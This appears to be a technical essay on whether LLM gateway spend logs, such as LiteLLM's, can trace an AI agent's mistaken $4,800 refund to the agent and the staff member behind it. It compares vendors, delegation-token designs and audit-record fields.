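| Tags on a key or team | The operator | It looks them up | How the operator classified the key or team |
| Tags in a request | The application | No | What the application wrote |
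| Name of the calling software | The software itself | No | What the software calls itself |

A key's owner and team reflect how someone set it up, perhaps a year ago, and don't change with who uses it today. LiteLLM keeps a separate table of deleted keys with their owners and teams, so an investigator could still look up a key that someone deleted after the refund.

The end-user value comes from a field called `user`. LiteLLM's documentation warns that people could "avoid" having their spending tracked by entering a different name there, because the customer report assigns the cost to the name in the request rather than the key's owner. To track spending correctly, LiteLLM recommends giving each user a key with their user ID on it and having back-end services use that key when they call a model for that user, which would also help an investigator.

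The field has no fixed meaning either. LiteLLM's documentation uses it to identify a customer of the operator's product. If the shop put its own customer's account number in this field, an investigator would learn who received the $4,800 but not who sent it.

Request tags in LiteLLM's examples contain a job number and a task name. Another tag names the calling software, so an operator can see how much a tool such as Claude Code costs, but any program can send that name.

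In a November study of a clinical research system, *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) found that an audit trail can look authoritative and still be wrong when agents state their own identities without verification.

### One key, three agents and forty staff

Suppose the shop's support team has three agents, one for chat, one for email and one for returned parcels, and all three can issue refunds. Forty staff members hand cases to the agents. To save effort, the team's manager created one virtual key for everybody. One afternoon, one of the agents sends the $4,800 refund. Both spend rows would then identify the caller like this:

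| Value | In both rows |
|---|---|
| Key | The hash of the shared key |
| Owner | The manager |
| Team | Support |
| End user | Empty |
| Tag | The software library that all three agents use |
| IP address | The server that runs all three agents |

The bill is correct. If each agent handles 500 conversations of this size in a day, the model calls cost about $14.18, which the support team owes whichever agent made them. But 120 combinations of agent and staff member could have produced the same two rows, which identify only the manager, who may have been on holiday. Even if a rota showed that only 12 people were working that afternoon, 36 combinations would remain, and the investigator would have to search the agents' own logs.

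Separate keys would help. One key per agent would identify only the agent in each row, while forty personal keys would identify only the person. To identify both from the key alone, the shop would need 120 keys, which someone would have to issue, replace and cancel. The team's total would be the same in every case, so dividing the bill between departments gives the shop no reason to do this work.

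### Agent and session identifiers in LiteLLM

By version 1.82.5, LiteLLM's spend table had columns for agent and session identifiers. An operator can register each agent under a unique name and link virtual keys to it. The agent's entry contains its total spending and its rate limits, including separate limits for each session. The entry also shows who created it, but has no dedicated column for a person responsible for the agent's actions.

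LiteLLM's daily totals for agents break spending down by key, model, provider, tool and type of request. They have no column for a person, because LiteLLM keeps users' daily totals in a different table. The spend rows are more useful here, because with an agent identifier in each row, the shop could reduce the 120 possibilities to 40.

The same version has a tool registry that records the key, team and software that first called each tool, and keeps a running count of calls. The refund tool's first caller might be a developer who tested it months before the mistake.

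LiteLLM has also built an agent gateway, which forwards requests to agents as its original proxy does to models. It uses Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents. The first highlight in LiteLLM's *[Preview] v1.80.10.rc.1* is the agent gateway "with Cost Tracking", which can price an agent by the query or by the token. According to LiteLLM's *What Is an Agent Gateway?*, the log of each call shows which agent was invoked, who invoked it, the inputs and the cost. These logs would be a much better starting point for the shop than the rows for the model calls.

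However, the model calls that an agent makes afterwards are separate requests, and LiteLLM can't connect them on its own. According to LiteLLM's *Agent Gateway (A2A Protocol)*, the gateway sends the agent a trace identifier and an agent identifier, and the agent's server has to forward both with its own model calls. If the developers forget this step, LiteLLM can't use the identifiers to group the calls into one run or charge them to the right agent.

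LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes two settings that let an operator reject any request without a trace identifier, one for calls to an agent and one for calls by it. The second exists so that the proxy can enforce a session's budget. It ensures that every call by the agent has an identifier, but a faulty program could still reuse one identifier for every case it handles in a day.

Kortam's *Secure shared AI agents with identity-aware access and spend controls* addresses a problem the shop also has, an agent that many people share. Its example is a finance agent that serves several business units. A user calls the agent through LiteLLM, which verifies the user's identity and passes their ID to the agent. The agent then calls a model under its own identity and, as LiteLLM's instructions specify, copies the verified ID into the `user` field.

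If the shop did the same, each model call would identify both the agent and the staff member. The agent's identity would come from its own credential, but the staff member's would depend on the agent's software copying the right value. If the software handled two people's cases at once and mixed up their IDs, it would attribute the cost and the refund to the wrong person. An investigator could catch the mix-up by comparing the model call with the original call to the agent, if both had the same trace identifier.

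### Login tokens mapped to virtual keys

Most large companies already verify their employees through an identity provider, a service such as Okta that handles logins. After a login, the provider issues a signed token containing claims about the employee, such as their email address or department. These tokens are unrelated to the units of text that models read.

LiteLLM can accept a login token in place of a virtual key. According to LiteLLM's *Map identities to Virtual Keys*, the proxy validates the token, finds the virtual key that the operator has mapped to one of the token's claims, and uses that key for permissions and usage tracking. If no mapping exists, the proxy can reject the request, create a new key, link an existing one or fall back on its ordinary rules for login tokens. LiteLLM's *Claude Code with Okta SSO (JWT Auth)* recommends that companies create keys automatically if they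 want to give each developer a separate budget.

This would give the shop forty personal keys without anyone handing them out. It would also make borrowed credentials less of a problem, since staff would no longer need to store a permanent key. But an operator can map many people to one key in LiteLLM's database. Because LiteLLM tracks usage by key, forty staff members sharing one might again be indistinguishable in the spend rows.

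API7's *JWT Claim Mappings* describes a gateway, AISIX, that avoids this. An operator can map a whole department to one key, and everyone in it gets the same permissions and limits. The usage events still record each person's identity from the login token. The shop could have one budget for the support team and a record of which of the forty people made each request.

LiteLLM checks which identity provider issued a token, and for which application, only if the operator has set the expected values. Without them, LiteLLM might accept a validly signed token that the provider issued for a different application.

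LiteLLM requires a paid Enterprise licence to verify callers through login tokens, but not to use virtual keys with budgets, rate limits and spend tracking, according to the comparison in its *Provisioning identities and issuing keys*. An organisation on the free version can see what each key spent, but has to trust that the right person was using it.

### Cost per agent at Kong, Langfuse, Speakeasy and Redpanda

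In the second half of 2026, three companies announced products that promise to show who is spending money on AI. They identify different things.

Kong's came in October. *Kong prices every AI request, and attributes it to the agent* (2026), an article on the API directory APIs.io, quotes Kong's complaint that companies can see how much they spend on AI but often can't explain what they spend it on. Kong's gateway prices each request and attributes the cost to an agent and to the workflow, region and business unit above it. In Kong's example, which uses invented figures, a company spends $500,000 a month on AI. The gateway attributes $27,000 to a customer support agent in a returns and refunds workflow, which belongs to North America within the Customer Experience business unit.

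Every link above the agent in that chain is a cost centre. The chain would help the company decide whether its refunds workflow is worth the money, but it includes no employee, customer or individual refund. Kong lists people among the things a business might want to attribute costs to, so a company using Kong could presumably add them. On Meetup, Kong advertised a talk on why "traditional cost centers break down with agentic AI" and on building "a shared accountability model between Finance and Engineering" for spending.

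Langfuse launched its gateway in public beta on 9 November. Every key belongs to a person or a service, and can also be linked to a team or cost center. A developer who uses a coding agent would have a personal key. The shop's support agent would more likely have a service key, which identifies the agent but not the staff member who gave it the case.

Operators can set Langfuse's gateway to record full prompts and responses, only usage and cost, or nothing. With full recording, an investigator could find the amount of 4800 next to the name of the service that requested it. Langfuse claims in its announcement that a standalone gateway "can only count tokens and cost". This is an exaggeration, because Cloudflare's and LiteLLM's gateways can store the text of requests.

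Speakeasy, a startup, began selling a service called AI Cost Control in July. It installs a program on employees' work computers that monitors their use of tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to SiliconANGLE's *Speakeasy service tracks enterprise-wide AI agent spending* (2026). The program links each session to the employee's work identity, even if the employee logged in to the AI tool with a personal account. Managers can break down the cost by employee, team, model, session, tool and MCP server.

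Speakeasy's chief executive, Sagar Batchu, argues that gateways miss much of a company's AI use because desktop applications and personal subscriptions bypass them. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is right. His product would identify an employee who used a coding agent on a laptop, but it would probably have no record of a support agent that runs on the shop's server. It also collects transcripts of employees' sessions, which is a lot of surveillance if the purpose is to report costs.

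| Product | Agent | Person | Cost centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong | Yes | Not in Kong's example | Workflow, region and business unit |
| Langfuse | If the key belongs to a service | If the key belongs to a person | Team or cost center, if the operator adds one |
| Speakeasy | The AI tool and the session | The employee | Team |

Speakeasy comes closest to identifying who acted, because it records the person, tool and session together. Kong and Langfuse can both identify the shop's support agent, which the shared key did not do. None of the three announcements describes a record of who authorized the agent to pay out money.

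Redpanda, which sells a platform for running agents, treats the agent most openly as an accounting unit. In its *Track Spend by Tag*, an operator tags an agent with a department, team or environment, and the platform attributes all the agent's model calls to those tags. If the support agent is tagged "customer service", all its costs go to customer service, even when it handles a case for someone in the warehouse.

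### One agent acting for another

So far, one agent has handled the refund, but many companies now divide the work among several agents. Suppose a staff member gives the customer's message to a coordinating agent. That agent decides that the customer needs a refund and passes the task to the support agent, which calls the refund tool. The staff member has delegated to the coordinating agent, which has in turn delegated to the support agent.

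A log can omit either end of this chain. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that systems often log an agent's call on a user's behalf as if the user had made it. In the shop, the log would show that the staff member had refunded $4,800. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes the opposite case, where the log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task.

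*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the chain from the final action back to the person can be missing even when each step looks in order. In a refund, for example, the staff member may have logged in, both agents may have valid credentials and the refund tool may accept the call. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

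The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard partly solves this problem. An ordinary login token has one subject, the user. With token exchange, an agent trades the user's token for a new one that also has an "act" claim, identifying the agent as acting for the user. If that agent delegates to another, the next exchange adds another level inside the claim. The token for the refund would have the staff member as its subject, the support agent as the current actor and the coordinating agent as the previous one.

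*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway that does this for dozens of MCP servers in production. Its developers began with users who logged in themselves, then added automated jobs with their own accounts. They adopted token exchange when agents began to act for users, because the audit log had to show both the agent and the user. According to the paper, when security reviewers asked what every agent had done for every user in the past month, the developers could find out with one query of the gateway's log. Before the gateway, each server kept its own log, if it kept one at all.

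Their hardest case resembles the refund. Many payment systems would identify the shop only by a single service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The gateway identifies the staff member, checks that this person may use the service account, and only then attaches the account's credentials to the call. It records both identities. The payment system's records might show only that the shop's account paid $4,800, so the gateway's log could be the only record that links the payment to a person.

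If the returned-parcels agent works through a queue overnight with no one present, its calls run under a service account. Kumar and colleagues' gateway deliberately prevents such an agent from obtaining a user's identity, so it can't impersonate an employee. But this also means no person is identified in the log, so the shop would need to record elsewhere who is responsible for the agent.

Token exchange has other limits. *HDP* (2026), which proposes a separate record of delegation by humans, notes that every exchange requires a reachable token server and produces a new token. It also finds that the standard does not provide for recording a specific person's authorization in the detail that agents' tasks require. The token would name the staff member whose case it was, but would not show that they had agreed to a $4,800 refund.

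### The fields in a record of delegation

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives sample code for an audit event that an agent should record when another agent calls it through A2A. The table shows this event filled in for when the coordinating agent passes the refund to the support agent.

| Field | The mistaken refund |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | The time of the event |
| Workflow ID | The whole case |
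| Span ID | The support agent's task |
| Parent span ID | The coordinating agent's task |
| Calling agent | The coordinating agent, with a verified identity |
| Agent called | The support agent |
| Task ID | The number of the refund task |
| Skill | Issuing refunds |
| Authorization scopes | Permission to issue refunds |
| Outcome | Completed |
| Duration | How long the task took |
| Error code | None |

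Unlike a spend row, this has no token counts or cost, but it does identify both agents and the permission the first one used. An investigator could follow the parent span from the support agent to the coordinating agent.

The trail stops there because the event has fields for agents but not for the staff member. It also has no field for the arguments or the amount, and its outcome is "completed" whether the refund is $48 or $4,800. Roitman's text recommends also logging the authorization token and a description of the task. If the token came from an exchange like the one at Kumar and colleagues' gateway, it could identify the staff member.

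Several proposals from 2026 include the person from the start. In *SMCP* (2026), a more secure version of MCP, each log entry records the end user and the chain of delegators. In *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, each entry records the whole chain, beginning with the original person or organisation. It also distinguishes the agent that chose the action from the one that carried it out, and lists the rules the system checked and the result of each check.

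SARC also records the authority the chain had at the time, which is whatever authority all its members shared. If the staff member could approve refunds of up to $500, the coordinating agent up to $200 and the support agent up to $100, the chain could refund up to $100. The entry for the $4,800 refund would show that the payment was 48 times the limit and whether the amount was checked.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds that the record needs a delegation identifier as well as a trace identifier, each with a link to its parent. A trace groups requests that technically belong together, but one delegation can lead to several traces, and one trace can include work for several people. For example, a staff member might tell the coordinating agent to clear the day's returns, and the agent might start 30 traces over the next eight hours.

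Together, these designs suggest the following fields for the refund. The last column shows what LiteLLM offers for each.

| Information | The mistaken refund | In LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Person it acted for | The staff member, from a verified login | The key's owner, or a `user` value that the agent copies |
| Chain of agents | The coordinating agent, then the support agent | One agent identifier in each spend row |
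| Action | A refund of $4,800, with the tool's arguments and result | In the record of an MCP call, with the result only if the operator adds it |
| Authority at the time | Refunds of up to $100 | The key's permissions for models and tools |
| Checks and their results | No check on the amount | The status of any guardrail |
| Delegation and its parent | The staff member's instruction to the coordinating agent | No dedicated column |
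| Trace and session | The requests that belong to the case | Both, if the applications send them |

A gateway could carry some of this information in the credential. *AIP* (2026) proposes a token that begins with a signed block from the person or system that starts the work. The block sets out what the agents may do, how many times they may delegate, when the permission expires and how much they may spend. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block naming the next agent and the purpose of the task. The agent can narrow the permissions but not widen them.

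When the work is finished, the last agent may add a block with the cost and a hash of the result. The token would then contain both a budget and a chain of responsibility, so the shop could use it to charge the support team and find the staff member. The shop would still need to store the result itself elsewhere.

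## Whether the billing origin explains the gaps

A gateway can meter usage with six items, none of which describes a tool's arguments, the outcome of an action or the person behind it. LiteLLM's default spend row contains all six and little else that would help an investigator. Gateways may leave out the rest because developers built them for billing, but four other causes could also have produced a similar row, and each leads to different predictions.

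| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Billing origin | Gateways built for metering leave out whatever the bill does not need. Debugging products keep more. Developers add more checks on cost than on anything else. |
| Position in the network | Every gateway lacks what happens outside its traffic, whatever its purpose, and can record it once the traffic passes through. |
| Confidentiality | Gateways keep sensitive text out of every log, and treat other personal data with similar caution. |
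| Storage and speed | Gateways leave out large fields and keep small ones. |
| Customer demand | Fields appear when customers ask for them. |

More than one of these can be true, and arguments, outcomes and principals may be missing for different reasons.

### Arguments and the 7 KB price entry

The gateway's position can't explain why the refund amount is missing, because the model's answer, including the figure 4800, passes through the gateway on its way to the agent's software. Helicone was in the same position and kept the text.

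LiteLLM's first spend table also stored the text, which weakens the billing explanation because a billing purpose evidently did not stop the developers from keeping it. That purpose may explain why they could remove the text about a week later, since budgets and totals did not depend on it. Helicone's founders could not have removed the text without losing the feature that let users rerun an old prompt.

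Confidentiality explains the defaults in Microsoft's API Management well, because Microsoft gives it as the reason for leaving payload logging off. It explains LiteLLM's defaults less well. By default, LiteLLM keeps conversations out of the operator's own database but, according to its *config_settings*, sends them to any logging tool the operator has connected, which may belong to another company. A developer worried mainly about leaks would more likely have done the reverse, though an operator who connects a logging tool such as Langfuse has arguably asked for the text to go there. LiteLLM's spend table also stores callers' IP addresses by default and, in recent versions, the email addresses of key owners.

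Still, confidentiality may have played some part in 2024. The table's rows also exposed virtual keys in plain text during the week they held conversations, so the developers may have been thinking about leaks.

Storage is a good reason to leave out whole conversations, since one call by a coding agent can contain 200 KB of text, but a poor reason to leave out tool arguments. The refund tool's order number and amount would take about 40 bytes, while LiteLLM's copy of the model's price entry, which no LiteLLM feature reads from stored rows, takes about 7 KB. A gateway that adds five million rows a day would store about 35 GB of price entries and 0.2 GB of arguments daily, before compression.

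The price entry shows that LiteLLM's developers were not leaving out 40-byte fields to save space. It does not prove that they valued prices more than arguments, because they may have copied it into the row along with other data and never checked its size. Speed does not explain the omissions either, because LiteLLM writes spend rows in batches, by default every 10 seconds, and the application does not have to wait for them.

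The developers could have saved a tool's arguments without the rest of the conversation, but for a long time they offered only a choice between saving all the text and saving none. The billing origin best explains this, because no charge depended on the arguments.

LiteLLM's later record of MCP tool calls counts against a stronger version of the claim. Its specification requires the call's arguments and makes the price optional, whereas a record designed only for billing would have required the price and left out the arguments. Developers of a product that began with billing could evidently design a more useful record once they were working on tool calls directly.

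### Outcomes beyond the gateway's reach

The gateway's position explains most of the missing outcomes. Even a gateway built for auditors has to rely on what the agent's software reports about the refund if it carries only model traffic.

LiteLLM's gateway receives each MCP server's reply to a tool call, but its record omits the result unless the operator has added code to save it, so the gateway's position can't be the whole explanation. Storage could be the reason, because a tool that searches documents may return far more text than it receives. Billing is an equally good explanation, since LiteLLM prices a tool call by server and tool, regardless of the result. Confidentiality is less likely, because arguments can be just as sensitive as results, and LiteLLM requires the record to include them.

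Billing does give a gateway a reason to record whether it delivered its service. According to LiteLLM's *Billable Request Metering*, a request is billable only if it returns a success code from a model endpoint, the MCP gateway or another agent. But if the payment system refused a refund in an otherwise normal reply, the web request would probably still return a success code, and LiteLLM would count it as billable.

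### Zero-cost requests and missing callers

A gateway can't log which of the shop's forty staff members gave the agent a case unless the application sends that information, so the gateway's position also partly explains the missing identity data. It doesn't explain why a gateway would accept a request without that information. The checks developers have built into their gateways are better evidence of what they considered important.

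If a request used tokens on a model with a price but the cost came out at $0, LiteLLM adds a diagnostic to the data it sends to logging tools. The diagnostic gives one of three reasons: a price was missing, the proxy did not apply the price, or the calculation failed. It also identifies the price entry and any missing rates. If cost tracking itself fails, another field holds the error message and debugging details.

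The same specification has no diagnostic for a missing actor. If LiteLLM has no value for the key's owner, team or end user, it leaves the field empty. In daily reports, LiteLLM groups usage without a key under the label "unattributed" and includes it in the totals, so the bill adds up even when the caller can't be identified.

Operators can, however, make LiteLLM reject requests that lack an identity. The table compares these checks with the ones for money.

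| Problem | What LiteLLM does | When |
|---|---|---|
| A billable request costs $0 | Logs a warning and adds a diagnostic | Automatically |
| The proxy can't confirm how much a key has spent | Refuses the request | If the operator turns this on |
| Recorded spending is under 90% or over 110% of the provider's bill | Sends an alert | If the operator turns this on |
| A request has no `user` value | Refuses the request | If the operator turns this on |
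| A request has no session identifier | Refuses the request or creates an identifier | If the operator chooses either |
| The proxy fails to save an entry in its configuration audit log | Counts the lost entry | If the operator collects these metrics |

The last row is evidence that LiteLLM's developers check more than costs. According to LiteLLM's *Prometheus metrics*, the proxy has, since version 1.113.0, counted the entries that are lost after about 30 seconds of retries. But these entries record changes to the proxy's settings, so the count would not reveal a missing record of a refund.

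There is also a practical reason to treat a missing price differently from a missing `user` value. The proxy's price list can be used to check whether a request should have had a cost, but it doesn't show whether a person should have been behind the request, and an overnight job might have none. An automatic warning for every request without a `user` value would produce many false alarms. The difference in defaults is therefore weaker evidence of priorities than it first appears.

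Developers' stated reasons for identity checks are more revealing. In an early version of LiteLLM's code, the optional check for a missing `user` comes directly after a check that the end user is within budget. LiteLLM's *Reject Client-Side Metadata Tags* describes a setting that stops applications from supplying their own labels, because false labels could affect budgets or the choice of deployment. More reliable labels would also help an investigator, but LiteLLM does not mention investigations.

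TrueFoundry, which sells another LLM gateway, offers a more general check. Its *Metadata Validation* feature lets an operator list the labels that every model request must have, and either block requests without them or only record the violation. One of TrueFoundry's examples requires a team and a cost centre so that every request appears correctly in cost reports. Another keeps development software away from a production gateway, so cost is not the only purpose. The shop could use the same feature to require a staff member's name.

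But the check runs only on input to a model. If an operator attaches it to MCP tool calls, it lets them through unchecked. The shop could require a staff member's name on both of the support agent's model calls, and the refund would still go through without one.

Portkey, another gateway vendor, instead checks for required labels when an operator creates a key or a workspace, according to its *Enforcing Request Metadata*. An investigator can learn from such a label what the key's creator entered, but not who used the key on the afternoon of the refund.

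Gateways can flag or refuse a request with no stated actor, but only if the operator sets this up. Even then, most of these checks only confirm that a field has a value, so a request with the user "test" would pass LiteLLM's check.

The other explanations account for little of the gap in recording principals. LiteLLM leaves end users out of its monitoring metrics by default to limit the metrics' size, which fits the storage explanation, but it still stores the end user in the spend table. A staff member's ID also takes only a few bytes. Of the three gaps, missing principals fit the billing explanation best, because a bill only needs to identify the payer.

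### How FutureSearch lost its customer labels

FutureSearch, a company that sells research by AI agents, found in June 2026 that identities had disappeared from its LiteLLM spend table. The company labels every model call with the customer's account and the task. About 30 seconds after a task ends, its billing software adds up the spend rows with that task's label and charges the customer.

After an upgrade, LiteLLM began removing these labels. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) explains that LiteLLM's developers introduced the change as a security measure, partly to stop callers from charging their usage to another team. The release notes listed it as a breaking change, and the proxy logged a warning each time it removed a label, but FutureSearch's staff missed both. The model calls still succeeded, and the providers still charged for them.

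FutureSearch stopped charging its customers for six and a half days. In the last 24 hours before its staff found the problem, LiteLLM recorded 74,636 requests and $1,507.95 of spending, and none of the rows had FutureSearch's labels. The total was still useful, but nobody could use those rows to divide it among the customers.

An engineer found the fault by accident when a cost dashboard had no data for a recent experiment. FutureSearch had alerts only for spending that rose too fast. It has since added one for labelled spending that falls below $5 in an hour and another for finished tasks with no recorded cost.

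FutureSearch's income depended on these labels, yet its staff took almost a week to discover they were missing. If the shop had lost the labels for its staff in the same way, the support team's bill would still have been correct, and the shop might not have noticed until it needed to investigate a refund.

The case also suggests that early choices last because other software comes to depend on them. Other companies' software relies on the spend table, so LiteLLM's developers can't freely change what it contains. Adding an optional field is much safer than changing a default. Developers therefore have a reason to keep a table as a billing ledger once it serves as one, even if they would design it differently today.

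### What customers asked for

Customer demand is hard to separate from the billing origin. MLflow's developers added rate limits because administrators were worried about budgets, so demand helped create the billing focus. Companies that then chose such a gateway were likely to ask for more cost features.

At least one identity check came from a customer's request. The notes for LiteLLM's code change *fix(key_management_endpoints.py): override metadata field value on update* link the option to require certain fields for a key or team to an issue a user had reported. LiteLLM later sold required fields as part of its Enterprise licence. In the example in *Enterprise Features*, the proxy treats a request without a `user` value as invalid. LiteLLM also lists exporting logs to durable storage "for compliance" among its Enterprise features, so some of its paying customers presumably want logs for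 more than billing.

In TechRadar's *Wanted*, Sammy Zoghlami, an executive at the cloud-software company Nutanix, names unexpected token bills and weak access controls as buyers' main problems with agents. He recommends a gateway for central policies and "a clear view of token accounting", but does not discuss reconstructing what an agent did. This is one vendor's opinion, so it is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

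Demand is a more convincing explanation of when the gaps began to close. Kumar and colleagues' gateway records both the agent and the user because security reviewers needed both. LiteLLM added its view of tool calls when its users were debugging agents. A history of cost tracking didn't prevent the developers from recording more in either case, though it may have affected what a new installation records by default.

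### Unix process accounting

Operating system designers faced a similar choice long before language models. Unix process accounting records the resources that each program uses. On Linux, where this feature is optional, the system writes a record when a program ends. According to *acct(5)*, the Linux manual page for the format, the record includes the user's ID, the start time, the processor time, the command's name and its exit status. It also shows whether the program used administrator privileges, but it does not contain the command's arguments.

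Suppose the shop had issued the refund with a command:

`refund --order 1182 --amount 4800`

The accounting record would show which user ran `refund`, how much processor time it took and that it finished without an error. It would not include the amount, so it would look the same if the amount had been 48. Linux has a separate system for security auditing, which can record a command's arguments.

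Different developers also left arguments out of this record of resource use, but they could easily have done so to save storage, which weakens its support for the billing explanation. A complete record in the current format takes only 64 bytes, 16 of them for the command's name. The refund command's arguments would add another 26 bytes, or about 40%. Saving storage is a much weaker reason for LiteLLM, whose 7 KB price entry could hold more than a hundred of these records.

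The operating system starts the command itself, so it has access to the command's arguments and the user account running it, whereas an LLM gateway only passes on a model's request to run a tool. Process accounting therefore identifies the actor better than a shared virtual key does, unless the user account is also shared.

The newer Linux format also stores the ID of the process that started the program. An investigator could use these IDs to trace a command back through the programs that led to it, much as a parent identifier links one agent's task to another's. A record of resource use can evidently include part of the chain of responsibility if its designers add a field like this one.

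### The standard for billing data in RFC 2975

A log built for billing might seem likely to be less reliable than one built for audit. Network engineers considered this question in RFC 2975, a memo on measuring the use of services such as dial-up internet and calls over the internet. Aboba, Arkko and Harrington (2000), in *Introduction to Accounting Management*, set different requirements for different uses of the data:

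| Use of the data | Tolerance for lost records |
|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Some loss is acceptable |
| Flat-rate billing | In theory, every record could be lost without affecting the bill |
| Billing by usage | Every record matters |
| Dividing costs between departments | Every record matters |
| Auditing | Every record matters |

The memo sets the same requirements for the last three uses. The operator should collect all the data, reconstruct missing entries as far as possible and keep the records for the required period. The system should also protect the data against alteration, verify its source and reject duplicates sent by an attacker. For an audit, data collection must be at least as reliable as the accounting process being audited.

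By this standard, a billing origin should have made gateway logs more reliable. PayPal's developers, for example, fixed a problem that lost usage records queued in memory, because departments' bills depended on those records. Aboba and colleagues had warned about the same weakness and recommended storage that survives a restart.

LiteLLM's logs sometimes fall short even as billing records. One example in its documentation suggests deleting spend rows after seven days, and its developers chose to drop a malformed row so that spend tracking could continue. Billing needs do not explain these choices, because a company that charges by usage has good reason to keep its records at least until customers can no longer dispute a bill. Storage and speed explain the deletions much better.

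The memo covers how reliably a system collects and protects data, but leaves the fields of a record to a companion document, so it doesn't establish whether a billing record should include arguments. The comparison also fails because a phone company charges for the call, which is usually what an auditor wants to check, while an LLM gateway charges for tokens. An auditor of the shop wants to check a refund that took place in another system, and even a perfectly reliable record of the tokens would not include it.

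### What billing records can prove

Billing gives an organisation a reason to log all its traffic, because somebody else has to pay for any model call missing from the log. LiteLLM's billable count also includes MCP and agent calls, so the company has a reason to count that traffic too. If the system that collects the count is unavailable, LiteLLM adds the missed requests to a later total.

Billing records can also be checked against the provider's own counts and invoices. LiteLLM's *Debugging a cost discrepancy* recommends comparing the gateway's request and token counts with the provider's over the same period of at least seven days. Differences under about 10% often come from rounding or requests close to midnight. A larger difference may mean the gateway miscounted or an application called the provider directly.

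Suppose the support agent handles 500 refund conversations a day, with two model calls in each. The gateway should record 7,000 requests in a week. If the provider's invoice shows 8,400, the shop should look for an application that uses the provider's key without going through the gateway. Ojewale and colleagues' chain of hashes can reveal that someone altered an old entry, but it can't reveal a request that nobody logged, the way an invoice can.

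But the invoice would not reveal the loss of a single conversation. If somebody deleted the two rows from the mistaken refund, the weekly total would be off by 0.03%, far below the 10% that LiteLLM treats as normal. The check helps find a continuing gap in coverage, but it doesn't prove that every row is present.

It also depends on getting usable figures. Some services call several models to answer one request, and LiteLLM used to log these requests with no tokens or cost. According to LiteLLM's *Pass-Through Cost & Usage Tracking*, such a service can now report its own totals, which LiteLLM records without recalculating. The shop would have one row for the whole request, with no breakdown by model.

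If the support agent has its own key, an investigator with only the billing records could answer some questions about the refund and not others:

| Question | What the billing records can establish |
|---|---|
| Was the agent active that afternoon? | Yes, someone used its key, and the rows show when |
| Which models did it use? | The model and provider for each call |
| Was it unusually busy? | Yes, by comparing its calls and tokens with other days |
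| Which department pays? | The team linked to the key |
| Did it call the refund tool? | Nothing certain |
| How much did it refund, and to whom? | Nothing |
| Which staff member gave it the case? | Nothing, unless a verified user ID is in the row |
| Did it have permission? | Only whether the key could use the model |

Billing records can sometimes rule an agent out. The support agent has to call a model before it issues a refund. If the payment system shows a refund at 3 a.m. and the agent's key has no calls between midnight and 6 a.m., someone or something else probably issued it. To be more certain, the investigator would need to confirm that the agent could not reach a model any other way, that it had no unfinished task from the evening before, and that nobody had deleted rows from that night.
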